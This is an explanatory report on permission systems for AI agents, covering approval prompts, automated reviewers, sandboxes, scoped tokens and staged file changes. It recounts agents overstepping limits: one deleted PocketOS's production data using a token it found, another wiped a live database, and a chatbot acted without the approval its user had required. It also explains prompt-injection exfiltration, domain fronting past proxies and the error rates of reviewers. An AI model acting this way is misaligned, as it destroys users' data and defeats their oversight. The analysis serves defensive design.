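Many ransomware groups now copy a victim's files, with or without encrypting them, and threaten to publish the copies. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 66% of organisations whose data was encrypted used backups to recover it, but backups do not stop attackers from publishing stolen copies.

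The security company Sophos commissioned a survey of 2,158 organisations, each with 100 to 5,000 employees, that ransomware had hit in the previous year. The table compares the outcomes with those in Sophos's 2025 report.

| Outcome of the attack | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers encrypted data | 36% | 40% |
| Attackers encrypted and stole data | 14% | 16% |
| Attackers demanded money without encrypting data | 6% | 2% |
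| The organisation stopped the attack | 44% | 41% |

In the 2026 report, attackers succeeded in 58% of cases. In 18% of all cases, they either stole data as well as encrypting it or demanded money without encrypting anything. Even with a perfect defence against encryption, attackers could still have threatened the victim in about three in ten of the successful attacks (18/58).

The true share may be higher, because theft leaves the original files intact and a victim may never notice it. Google found data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions it observed in 2025, according to VPN Central's *Google warns ransomware actors are shifting tactics as profits fall*. CyberMaterial reports that 65% of the extortion claims handled by the insurer Resilience in the second half of 2025 involved no encryption, up from 49% in the first half. These samples can't be compared directly with Sophos's, which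 includes attacks that victims stopped.

Restricting reads on the victim's computers would prevent only some of these thefts. The CL0P group steals data from as many of one supplier's customers as it can, then extorts each separately. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) notes that the whole attack often takes place outside the victim's network.

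Data theft without encryption also seems to bring in less money than it used to. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports Coveware's view that groups may return to encryption to regain leverage. In Sophos's surveys, the share of attacks that ended in encryption rose from 50% to 56%, which fits that view. So the Windows rule still addresses a real threat, though it covers less of that threat than it did in 2017.

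### What happens to a file after an agent reads it

An agent's language model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the harness has to send the provider whatever the model reads. If Ana asks an agent to sort her letters by sender, the text of the letters leaves her computer even if nothing goes wrong.

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company normally keeps data from Claude Code for 30 days, or for five years if a user on a consumer plan lets Anthropic use it to improve its models. Some business customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep none. Claude Code also stores a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's computer, for 30 days by default. A secret from a well-protected file can therefore be copied into a transcript that lacks the same protection.

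Research on agent permissions has largely ignored disclosure to the provider. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only one, GAAP, that accounts for users who want to keep private data from the provider.

An agent can also disclose what it has read by putting it in an email, a web form or a public post. Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, and a buyer went there as a result.

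Programs that an agent starts can leak data too. Zhong and colleagues describe a build command that runs a malicious component, which silently reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. An approval prompt would show only an ordinary build command.

Leaks made up 17% of the harm in the study, but they are the hardest kind to repair. Ana can restore an overwritten letter from a backup and replace a leaked password, but she cannot make a stranger forget her medical history, so YoloFS prompts the user before a program reads something sensitive.

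Denying all reads would make an agent useless, because it finds out what to do by reading. Ana's receipts agent had to open files to find the receipts, and a coding agent has to read a program before it can fix it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a Claude Code default that resembles the Windows rule. Sandboxed shell commands can read almost the whole computer but can change files only in the working directory.

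A secret leaks only if the agent can access it, the agent or one of its programs reads it, and there is some way to send it out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak.

### Denying reads of named secrets

The simplest defence is a list of files that the agent may not read, such as SSH keys and saved passwords. Few tasks require these files, so the list seldom blocks legitimate work. Claude Code's denyRead setting holds such a list, which the operating system enforces for commands in the sandbox.

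A University of Vermont guide explains that Claude Code's own file tools run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's denyRead setting does not cover them. An ordinary permission rule that denies reading is safer, because Claude Code applies it to its file tools and also adds it to the sandbox's limits. The guide notes that the sandbox does not run directly on Windows, where an agent could still open a denied file with a script.

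A list also protects only the secrets someone remembered to add, and people leave passwords in old notes, scripts and project settings. Anthropic gives an example of a stricter configuration that denies the whole home folder and then allows the project folder. This covers forgotten secrets elsewhere in the home folder but not those inside the project. The configuration would not suit Ana, whose receipts are scattered among her private papers.

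### Limiting where data can go

If an agent has to read private files, the harness can limit where the agent sends them. Claude Code routes network traffic from sandboxed commands through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved domains and prompts the user to approve or reject new ones. A command that had read Ana's letters could contact the approved domains but not an attacker's server.

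This defence also relies on file restrictions. Anthropic warns that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out SSH keys, and that without file limits, it could alter system files to gain network access.

Large websites are a weak point. Many programming tasks need github.com, where anyone can open an account, so an agent that can upload files there may be able to upload them to an attacker's project. The proxy also checks only the site's name and does not inspect the encrypted traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that a program could exploit this with domain fronting, in which the visible part of a request names an approved site and the encrypted part names a different one on the same hosting service. Companies can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but few home users would.

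The harness has to reach the model's provider, so this approach cannot keep private data from it. A list of domains also treats all data alike, but Ana may want an agent to email her accountant a receipt and not a medical letter. Information-flow control can make that distinction. Kolluri and colleagues caution that whether to release private information often depends on the situation, so they favour asking the user about each action over a blanket permission.

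### Keeping secrets out of the agent's account

An agent that runs under its own account, as in Microsoft's agent workspace, cannot read personal files that nobody has shared with that account. Ana does not have to list the secrets she wants to protect, so the ones she has forgotten about are protected too.

The user still has to share whatever the task needs. In the agent workspace, this means giving the agent access to all six personal folders, and Microsoft warns that malicious text in a document could lead an agent to send data out.

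Login details need different treatment because an agent may have to use a login without needing to know the password. Claude Code on the web runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and a proxy handles the login to GitHub so that the user's credentials never enter the sandbox. The agent therefore cannot reveal those credentials if hidden text in a file tells it to, but it might still follow hidden instructions to misuse its access to GitHub.

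### Data in remote services

A connector is a program that lets an agent use another program or an online service, such as a mail account or a cloud drive. To connect an account, the user typically signs in to the service and agrees to a set of permissions. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the connector sends with each request to prove that the user authorised it. OAuth is the usual standard for this process.

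Suppose Ana's agent deletes a message from her online mailbox. The harness sends an encrypted request to the mail service, which deletes the message from its own disks. No program opens a protected file on Ana's computer, so Controlled Folder Access has nothing to check. A list of approved domains does not help either, because requests to read and delete messages go to the same service. If the agent deletes a file from a cloud drive, the drive's synchronisation program, which Windows probably trusts, may then delete the copy on Ana's computer.

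The harness can check calls to a connector, much as it checks calls to its file tools. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission. But ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser, had no such settings and could open Gmail freely. ChatGPT's restrictions therefore applied to one route into the mailbox but not another, just as rules on file tools do not apply to the shell.

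Every route ends at the mail service, so the service is the best place for the check. It can limit what each token permits and distinguish a request to read one message from a request to delete a thousand.

### A database role for one task

Databases have long offered detailed permissions of this kind. Suppose Ana runs a small online shop and wants an agent to look for late orders each evening and leave notes for her staff. The shop's database has a table of orders, which includes customers' names and addresses, and a table of notes. The agent needs the dates of each order but not the customers' details, and it never needs to delete anything.

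Ana can create a view, a saved query that works like a table but shows only selected columns, and a role, an account in the database with its own permissions. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the commands are:

```sql
CREATE VIEW order_dates AS
  SELECT order_id, ordered_on, shipped_on FROM orders;
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON order_dates TO shop_agent;
GRANT INSERT ON notes TO shop_agent;
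```

SELECT is permission to read, and INSERT is permission to add rows. A new role normally starts with no access to existing tables, so the rule for an operation *o* on a table or view *d* is:

allow(*o*, *d*) ⇔ (*o*, *d*) ∈ {(read, order_dates), (insert, notes)}

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the dates of an order through the view | Allowed |
| Add a note about a late order | Allowed |
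| Read customers' addresses in the orders table | Refused |
| Change or delete an existing note | Refused |
| Delete an order, or the whole orders table | Refused |

The database applies this rule whether the agent uses a connector or a script, and hidden instructions cannot change it unless the agent finds another login. The agent could still fill the notes table with nonsense or send the order dates to a stranger.

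A limited database role would have prevented a data loss in July 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame") that a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a tool that empties a scratch database before using it, and mistakenly gave the tool the live database. The tool reset all 22 tables. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources.

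If the agent's role had lacked permission to delete rows or remove tables, the reset would have failed. But the developer had also asked the agent to fix the database's structure. That work requires broader permissions, so the agent would have needed a separate test database for it.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

Permissions inside a database do not protect it from someone who can delete the storage that holds it. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database (the live one that customers depend on) this way on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

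Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request. Railway deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

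PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But the token covered the entire account, so anyone holding it could also delete volumes in any project. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token. The agent's written rules also prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested, and the agent listed those rules when Crane asked why it had deleted the data.

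Controlled Folder Access would not have prevented any of this, because the agent read a file, which the Windows rule allows, and then deleted data on another company's computers. Blocking reads of a list of secret files would have helped only if someone had remembered where the token was. A list of approved domains would probably have included Railway, since the agent's work involved systems there.

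The deleted volume also held PocketOS's backups, and the newest other copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting company's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all the data. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively unlimited, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

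A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped the deletion. A token for managing the production website's domains might still have allowed it, because the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act without limiting what it can do there. Crane argues that services should also limit tokens by operation, as Ana's database role does.

Railway's connector for agents is more restrictive. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share. The connector offers a fixed set of tools and uses tokens that soon expire. An agent that finds an old token in a file can still bypass the connector, as the one at PocketOS bypassed Railway's website, although Abdelwahab claims that these restrictions make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. After the incident,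 Railway added the same delay to deletion requests that programs send directly, which protects a volume even from an agent whose token permits deleting it.

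## What happens after a refusal: notifications, approval prompts and automated reviewers

Controlled Folder Access blocks a change and then notifies the user. In most AI agents, the harness instead pauses before an action and asks the user to approve it. Some agents now send the request to a second model, which approves or refuses it on the user's behalf. All three arrangements can apply the same rule about files, but they differ in who makes the exceptions and how much thought goes into each one.

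### The Windows sequence

When Ana's photo program tries to overwrite beach.jpg, Windows refuses the write, and the program will probably display an error message, according to the technology site How-To Geek. Windows then shows a notification headed "Unauthorized changes blocked", with the names of the program and the folder. It also records the block as event 1123 in the event log and adds it to the protection history. Microsoft's *Protection History in the Windows Security App* explains that the history keeps events for two weeks and that only administrators can review the details of threats.

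If Ana does nothing, her photo stays as it was. In *Windows Defender options* (2021), a user on Microsoft's support forum complained that after a block they could only allow the program, not remove or quarantine it. The complaint is understandable, but doing nothing is already safe.

*How To Configure Allowed Apps for Controlled Folder Access* (Čitaković, 2026) explains how to allow a blocked program. Ana signs in as an administrator, opens the ransomware protection settings and selects the option to allow an app. Clicking the notification is a shortcut. She confirms the administrator-level change at the Windows prompt, then picks the program from a list of recently blocked apps or finds its file on the disk. She then restarts the program and repeats her edit. Microsoft added the list of recently blocked apps in October 2018, according to Windows Central's *How to allow apps blocked by ransomware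 protection on Windows 10*.

A person without administrator rights can't allow an app through Controlled Folder Access. In *Can't View "Allow an app through Controlled Folder Access"*, jimbei (2024) describes a standard user who got only an error about lacking permission to view the page. jimbei wanted Windows to prompt for an administrator's approval at that point. Nobody replied to the post.

The wording of a block message can also confuse people. In *protected folder access*, another question on Microsoft's forum, a user quotes the message as "Your administrator has blocked this action". On a home computer, the person reading this is often the administrator and has not knowingly blocked anything.

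### Refusing and asking

If Ana's agent tries to run a PowerShell script to rename her 200 letters, a harness that requires approval will display the command and wait for her to approve or reject it. Approval takes one click and can be limited to that command, which is a much narrower exception than adding PowerShell to the Windows list of allowed apps.

The Windows sequence is better when the user isn't paying attention. If Ana ignores the notification, the blocked program still can't change her photos, and everything else on the computer keeps running. If she ignores an approval prompt, her letters are also safe, but the agent stops until she answers. Rejecting the command may mean that the letters never get renamed, and approving it is the quickest way to resume the task, so a distracted user will tend to approve.

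Refusing first works only if the rule rarely blocks anything legitimate. An agent would be unusable if Ana had to open the security settings for each change it needed to make.

Microsoft has also tried asking users for approval first, in Windows Vista, which displayed a prompt before any change to the system itself, such as installing software. Fathi (2008), a Microsoft vice president, reported in *User Account Control* that home users with administrator rights approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. He was concerned that people were answering out of habit. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. When Microsoft tried clearer designs, 83% of participants could explain the prompt, but Fathi gives no figure for whether they also made better decisions.

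One useful side effect of Vista's prompts was that developers rewrote their software to avoid triggering them. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. Prompts from agents are less likely to have this effect, because an agent composes new commands for each task.

### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; its earlier figure was 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

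A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99%. The contrast with plans suggests that people do read when decisions are larger and less frequent, though they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than for safety.

Many users avoid the prompts. Some have written broad allow-rules, and 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites Wang and colleagues' review of 59 papers and 21 commercial systems, which concluded that current designs leave users to choose between approval fatigue and uncontrolled agents.

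#### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to measure whether people notice a dangerous command in an approval prompt. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

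The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, judging the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The overlap between them follows from Anthropic's totals:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected it about 5% of the time. The reviewer's rejection rate did not change with session length.

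The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own files. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any harm. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and does not follow the same person through a session. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the reviewer than the ambiguous ones that agents produce in real work. And the experiment did not measure how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked, without which a score of 89% means little, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. (Anthropic has measured this separately.)

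Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a detailed criticism of it.

#### Earlier research on warnings

The decline over a session fits earlier findings on other kinds of warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday the students downloaded and ranked apps from an app store the researchers had built, and each download displayed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested certain risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had checked that they knew which permissions these were.

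At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same style of warning and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and an agent can produce that many in minutes. Their attention partly recovered after a day or more without warnings, so an agent that asks less often might get better answers.

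Warnings can work well in other settings. *Alice in Warningland*, a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Most people rarely see these warnings, and the browser keeps the page closed unless the user insists on opening it. This is closer to how Windows handles a refusal than to an agent's approval prompt.

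#### People without a technical background

Most of the evidence on agents comes from programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who are more like Ana. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

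| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved or denied every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and passed the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Even the weakest of these results is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had frequent reasons to refuse. In real use, unrequested actions are presumably much rarer and easier to miss.

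The rules set in advance did worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postpones the decision to a moment when the user is busy. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this arrangement, participants approved 133 at a prompt. Every action that touched private data was unrequested, so a "never" rule for that data would have blocked them all without stopping any requested action, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

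In the middle row of the table, the model correctly passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users then approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer that refers uncertain actions to the user can therefore lose much of the protection it has gained.

Participants had no real money or files at stake, and the difference between the second and third arrangements was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so that feeling was not a good guide to how well protected they were.

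### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic built auto mode to replace most approval prompts with a model's decision. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's engineers describe how it handles each action:

1. Fixed rules run first. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, and so do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
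2. File edits inside the project folder also go ahead without review.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages.
4. In the first stage, the reviewer answers yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. The actions it passes run at once.
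5. If the first stage objects, a second stage looks at the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
6. If the second stage also objects, the harness refuses the action. It gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to get round the block.
7. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running somewhere with no way to ask, the harness stops it.

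This is close to the Windows sequence. Auto mode refuses the action, leaves the files alone, and lets the work continue without waiting for an answer. Unlike Ana's photo program, which can only fail, the agent learns why the action failed and can try something else.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages so instructions hidden in them cannot reach the reviewer. A separate filter scans this material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. In Anthropic's tests, giving the reviewer the extra text also made it worse at catching overeager actions.

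However, the reviewer often cannot check details that the agent found for itself. If Ana asks the agent to delete duplicates and it decides to delete a folder called "old copies", the reviewer can see the command but not whether the folder really holds copies.

Step 2 is a weak point for personal files. Anthropic skips review at this step because programmers can inspect edits with version control, but few people use that for letters. If Ana starts the agent in her Documents folder, that folder becomes the project folder, and the agent's editing tools can overwrite anything in it without review unless a rule or protected path prevents it. Zhong and colleagues' study suggests that more than half of the harm stays inside the project folder.

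#### Error rates

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 by Anthropic staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

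In a session with 500 ordinary actions, the expected number of false blocks is:

first stage alone: 500 × 0.085 ≈ 42  
both stages: 500 × 0.004 = 2

An agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage makes auto mode usable but also lets through more of the harmful actions.

The 17% miss rate comes from a small sample, in which the reviewer missed about nine actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harm that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later.

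In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project) without meaning it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions to prevent this but has not found a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

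False blocks can outnumber correct ones even when the error rate is low. If 10 in every 10,000 actions go too far, then at Anthropic's rates the reviewer would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so around five in six refusals would be mistakes. If each refusal produced a prompt, users would soon learn to click through those too. Letting the agent try another approach avoids this, and a false block usually leads to just one retry.

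#### Tests since March

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of all Apollo's attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed.

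Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. In one way this is better than the evidence from the test environment, because the users had something to lose. But they chose the mode themselves, so those using auto mode may have been doing less risky work.

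Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, called auto-review. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compares it with the reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code. Codex's reviewer also receives shortened versions of what the agent's tools return, and it can run read-only queries, so it could look inside Ana's "old copies" folder before allowing the agent to delete it. The risk is that a file in the folder could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer.

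Vague requests are a problem for automated reviewers in general. In AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks, an agent is asked to do things like cancel jobs or clean up old branches, and each task has a definite list of what it may touch. Yan notes that when the benchmark's requests were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. It helps to state clearly what is authorised, so Ana would be better protected by "delete the files in old copies" than by "tidy up".

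Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July 2026. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's full-access mode and 5.83% of the time with auto-review on. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

The comparison does not establish that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. OpenAI's reviewer, auto-review, had a much larger measurable effect, preventing about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has released a new version of auto-review since the test.

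### Permissions in five commercial agents

An approval setting protects the user only if the prompt appears. In tests of commercial agents, Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot did not always show one. They set its permission to create email drafts to "Needs approval", but it created a draft without asking. The browser's log recorded the request with the label "approvalRequired: false". When they asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

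No other setting let a user approve each draft. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

Michael and Roesner could find no setting in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened, even weeks later if the session was still in the app's history. The only permanent remedies they found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. Controlled Folder Access is better here because an administrator can remove a manual exception at any time.

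Codex disclosed its reviewer most clearly. Auto-review was off by default, and users could turn it on or off with a visible setting, but only for all tools at once. ChatGPT's chat mode used a model to tighten its permissions. It refused to send an email that Michael and Roesner had written to look like a prompt injection, even though they had asked it to send the email.

Anthropic has since become more open about automated approval, announcing in October that an automated check would approve safe actions by default in most Claude apps. It is still unclear whether "Needs approval" now always produces a prompt, or whether Cowork users can withdraw access to a folder.

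Academic designs also have gaps. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Twelve relied for enforcement on ordinary code or the user's decisions, which are more predictable than a model's judgement, but none of those twelve combined a formally precise policy with little effort for the user.

It is also unclear which design is best. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested six permission assistants with simulated users. Involving the user improved privacy and security, but no assistant did best in every context. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one. For example, if Ana lets an agent delete one old invoice, she has not necessarily agreed to let it delete the others.

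### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

A fixed rule treats a command to delete old branches the same way whether or not the user wanted them deleted. An automated reviewer that uses a model can compare the command with the user's request, so it can allow most of an agent's work and still stop some harmful actions.

But a reviewer's mistakes give a persistent agent more chances. Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and an agent tries three different ways of doing the same harmful thing. If the reviewer judged each attempt independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

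1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that has detected a danger once is likely to detect it again. Still, the calculation shows why Claude Code limits the number of refusals in a row. If a sandbox enforces a fixed rule, the third attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, unless the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox.

The two approaches work better together. Let *D* be the set of actions that fixed rules deny and *S* the set that they allow without review. Then for an action *a*:

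allow(*a*) ⇔ (*a* ∉ *D*) and (*a* ∈ *S* or the reviewer approves *a*)

Claude Code follows roughly this order. Few tasks require changes to login details, backups or the agent's own settings, so those changes belong in *D*. Reading ordinary files could be in *S* if leaks are not a concern. The reviewer then handles the actions where the user's intention matters.

Anthropic has also added "hard deny" rules that forbid the reviewer to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. These rules are less dependable than a sandbox's limits because a model still has to recognise that an action falls under one of them.

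The user's role is harder to define. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment had checked every command that the reviewer allowed, they would have caught only six more dangerous commands out of 1,053. People do better when prompts are rare and in plain language, so a harness should prompt them only for a few important decisions, such as permanently deleting a folder that the user never mentioned.

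None of this does much to protect Ana's letters, which the agent needs permission to change. If she had to approve 200 changes one by one, she might well stop reading the prompts.

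## Staged changes and undo as an alternative to refusing writes

Ana would not need to approve 200 changes one by one if she could easily undo the bad ones. A companion feature to Controlled Folder Access restores files after a ransomware attack, but it works separately and depends on Windows recognising the attack, and an agent's mistakes rarely look like one. Some researchers have therefore combined protection and recovery through staging, which keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them.

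### Recovery from ransomware in Windows

Controlled Folder Access keeps no copies of the files it protects. If ransomware gets past it, or encrypts a folder that is not on its list of protected folders, the user needs a backup. The Windows Security page that contains the Controlled Folder Access setting also offers Ransomware data recovery, which connects Defender to the user's cloud storage, usually Microsoft's OneDrive.

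Lawrence explains on text/plain that a backup alone may not be enough, because the backup software might replace good copies with encrypted ones and the user needs to know which files to restore. When Defender detects a ransomware attack, it tries to stop the program and sends the storage service the time of the infection. The service can then pause backups until Defender reports that the computer is clean, and use the infection time to work out which files may be damaged.

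According to Microsoft's *How to detect ransomware and recover files using OneDrive*, OneDrive shows the user some suspicious files to confirm, gives instructions for cleaning every device, and then restores the user's files to their state before the attack. People without a Microsoft 365 subscription get their first recovery free. Subscribers can also restore their files at any other time.

The restore also undoes changes to undamaged files. Microsoft's *Restore your OneDrive* says that users can choose a point up to 30 days back and undo everything after it. The restore moves newer files to the OneDrive recycle bin and cannot recover anything permanently deleted from there. Microsoft's *OneDrive Files Restore user guide* adds that a restore always applies to the entire OneDrive and does not reverse changes to sharing.

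Undoing some recent work is reasonable after ransomware, when the alternative may be losing everything. It suits an agent's mistakes less well. Suppose Ana's agent deletes 12 of her letters while renaming the rest. Defender does not detect an attack, so OneDrive copies the deletions to the cloud as usual, and Ana has to notice the loss herself. She can then take the 12 letters out of the recycle bin, if she knows which ones are missing, or restore everything, which also undoes the renaming and whatever else she has done since.

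### How YoloFS stages changes

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues designed after studying agents' mistakes, stages an agent's changes instead of refusing them or applying them immediately. It runs on Linux, between the agent and the ordinary file system. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only records the deletion.

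The agent sees its own changes as if they had taken effect, so it can edit a program and then test the edited version. If the agent opens the file at location *p*, it gets:

- the staged version, if the agent has changed *p*
- an error, if the agent has deleted *p*
- the original, in all other cases

Renaming a file adds a record that points the new name to the old contents. If Ana's agent renamed 200 letters, YoloFS would write 200 short records and copy none of the letters.

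The user can list the staged changes at any time. When the user commits them, YoloFS repeats the recorded actions on the real files. Discarding them leaves the real files unchanged. The user can also keep the changes staged while the agent continues working.

#### Snapshots

An agent may detect a mistake several steps after making it. YoloFS can take a snapshot of the staged files at any point, for instance after each command, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot without involving the user.

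Some ordinary file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, also offer snapshots. But YoloFS's *Design and implementation* points out that restoring a snapshot discards everything that came after it, including the evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

#### Permission while the agent works

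Staging protects files from being changed but not from being read, so YoloFS also has access rules. Each file or folder can have one of five: allow, read-only, deny, hidden or ask, which is the default. A hidden file appears not to exist. A subfolder's rule overrides its parent folder's rule, so Ana could deny access to Documents but allow it in Documents\Expenses. Claude Code's rules do not let her do this.

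In the build example from Zhong and colleagues, the hidden script corrupts the user's private SSH key as well as leaking it. If the user has allowed access to the project folder and set no rule for the key, YoloFS would handle the build as follows:

1. The build reads and writes files in the project folder without any prompts. YoloFS stages everything it writes.
2. The script tries to open the private key in the user's .ssh folder. YoloFS suspends the script before it can read anything.
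3. The user sees the location of the key, the type of access and the name of the program requesting it, and can allow or deny the access once or make the answer a rule.
4. The user denies access and applies the rule to the whole .ssh folder. The script gets an error, and has no key to send.
5. The agent receives a list of the files that the build changed, and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
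6. The user commits or discards the changes that remain.

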